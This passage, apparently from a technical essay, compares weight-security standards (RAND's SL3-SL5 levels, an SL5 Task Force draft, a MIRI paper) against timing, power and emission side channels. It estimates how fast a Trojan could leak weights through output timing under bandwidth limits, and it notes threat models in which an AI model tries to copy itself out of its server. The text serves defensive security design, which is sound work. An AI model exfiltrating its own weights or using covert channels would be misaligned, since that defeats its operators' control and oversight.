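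An operator can choose differently for each observer. The theorem can already cover clients and co-tenants if the server releases output at fixed times and runs on a machine it doesn't share. An operator who has to share machines or wants to send each token immediately also needs a contract for the accelerator.

### What weight-security standards require

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five security levels for AI developers, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, SL4 should stop most operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND calls these levels benchmarks rather than a formal standard.

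| Level | Measures that affect side channels and covert channels |
|---|---|
| SL3 | No sharing of machines with other organisations |
| SL4 | A separate room, protection against the simplest attacks on electromagnetic emissions, a hardware limit on output, and confidential computing |
| SL5 | Running time independent of the weights, noise and delays on external connections, and formal verification of critical hardware |

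By SL3, the operator has already excluded co-tenants, so the theorem doesn't need to cover them. RAND set this rule for general security, but it also addresses memory contention. At SL4, RAND asks for a TEE that resists physical attacks, and notes that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet offer this.

RAND comes closest to the candidate theorem with its SL5 rule of "constant inference time," which requires that the computation's running time not depend on the values of the weights. Taken literally, this rule is too strict for a normal language model, because the weights determine when an answer ends. Adding "for the same released output" to the requirement would solve that problem.

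The rule is also too narrow, because it covers how long a computation takes but not the contention it causes or the power it draws. RAND deals with some of these in other measures but does not say how to combine them into one guarantee.

RAND suggests adding noise and time delays to external connections. Sun and Xiao's attack tolerated so much noise that an operator would do better to follow this suggestion with fixed release times.

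The SL4 limit on output also restricts timing channels, although RAND intends it to stop direct copying. RAND's example limit is 5% of the size of the weights per year. For one terabyte of weights, that is 50 GB per year, or about 12,700 bits per second. If a token takes four bytes, that limit lets the server send about 400 tokens per second.

Suppose a Trojan sends the smallest standard Ethernet frames, which are 64 bytes long. The limit then allows about 25 frames per second. If the receiver can distinguish 1,024 possible sending times for each frame, timing adds 10 bits per frame, or about 250 bits per second. That is only 2% of what the frames can carry directly, and leaking a terabyte through timing alone would take about 1,000 years.

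If the limit allows 5% of the weights to leak per year, a Trojan that used the whole allowance would need 20 years to leak them all, or two years if it could compress them to a tenth of their size. RAND recommends assuming at least that much compression when setting the limit. At the same rate, a 256-bit key would leak in a fiftieth of a second.

RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use.

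*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into a first set of detailed requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new hardware. Its threat model includes side-channel attacks and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the server.

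The draft mostly removes channels by design. It separates the whole network from the outside world, so no public client can time the model's answers. Systems that use the weights directly run in Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the network that each occupy a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. The draft leaves the exact limit open because it depends on the attacker and the size of the model.

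Such a limit controls how much data leaves, but not when. Hardware that sends frames at fixed intervals, using dummy frames when there is no data to send, would control both. Shafiee and colleagues' memory controller uses dummies in a similar way.

Physical protection covers the power row of the obligations table. The draft requires shielding against radio signals and filtering of the power supply, so that nobody can analyse the power line from outside. The servers that hold the weights also go in shielded racks. How much the racks must weaken a signal is still undecided, but the requirement should account for attacks like *Kraken*, which detected a dependence on the weights from up to a metre away.

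The draft also narrows the set of programs the theorem has to cover. Accelerators in an enclave may run only signed code, so an attacker cannot simply load a Trojan. Thiergart and colleagues point out that signatures are not enough, because an attacker who controls the host might run approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. They suggest having the accelerator's firmware check the order, or combining operations into larger GPU kernels and verifying those. A proof could then cover a fixed list of programs instead of every possible one. To support the candidate theorem, the verification would have to cover timing as well as results.

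Side channels can also matter when the data centre's owner is the possible adversary. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers international agreements that restrict how countries use AI chips. Inspectors could attach network devices that intercept the chips' traffic, but these work only if they intercept nearly all communication, and a covert channel through power or timing could bypass them. The paper proposes adding defences to existing data centres, which would not require waiting for new chips.

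A contract for accelerator timing, by contrast, would probably need the manufacturer's help from the start. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in accelerators take years to develop, and that customers have to influence a design while the manufacturer is still planning it. Their main requests are a secure hardware identity, memory the host cannot read, encrypted links between chips, protection against tampering, and checks on the code that runs. A customer who also wants a timing guarantee would have to add it to that list.
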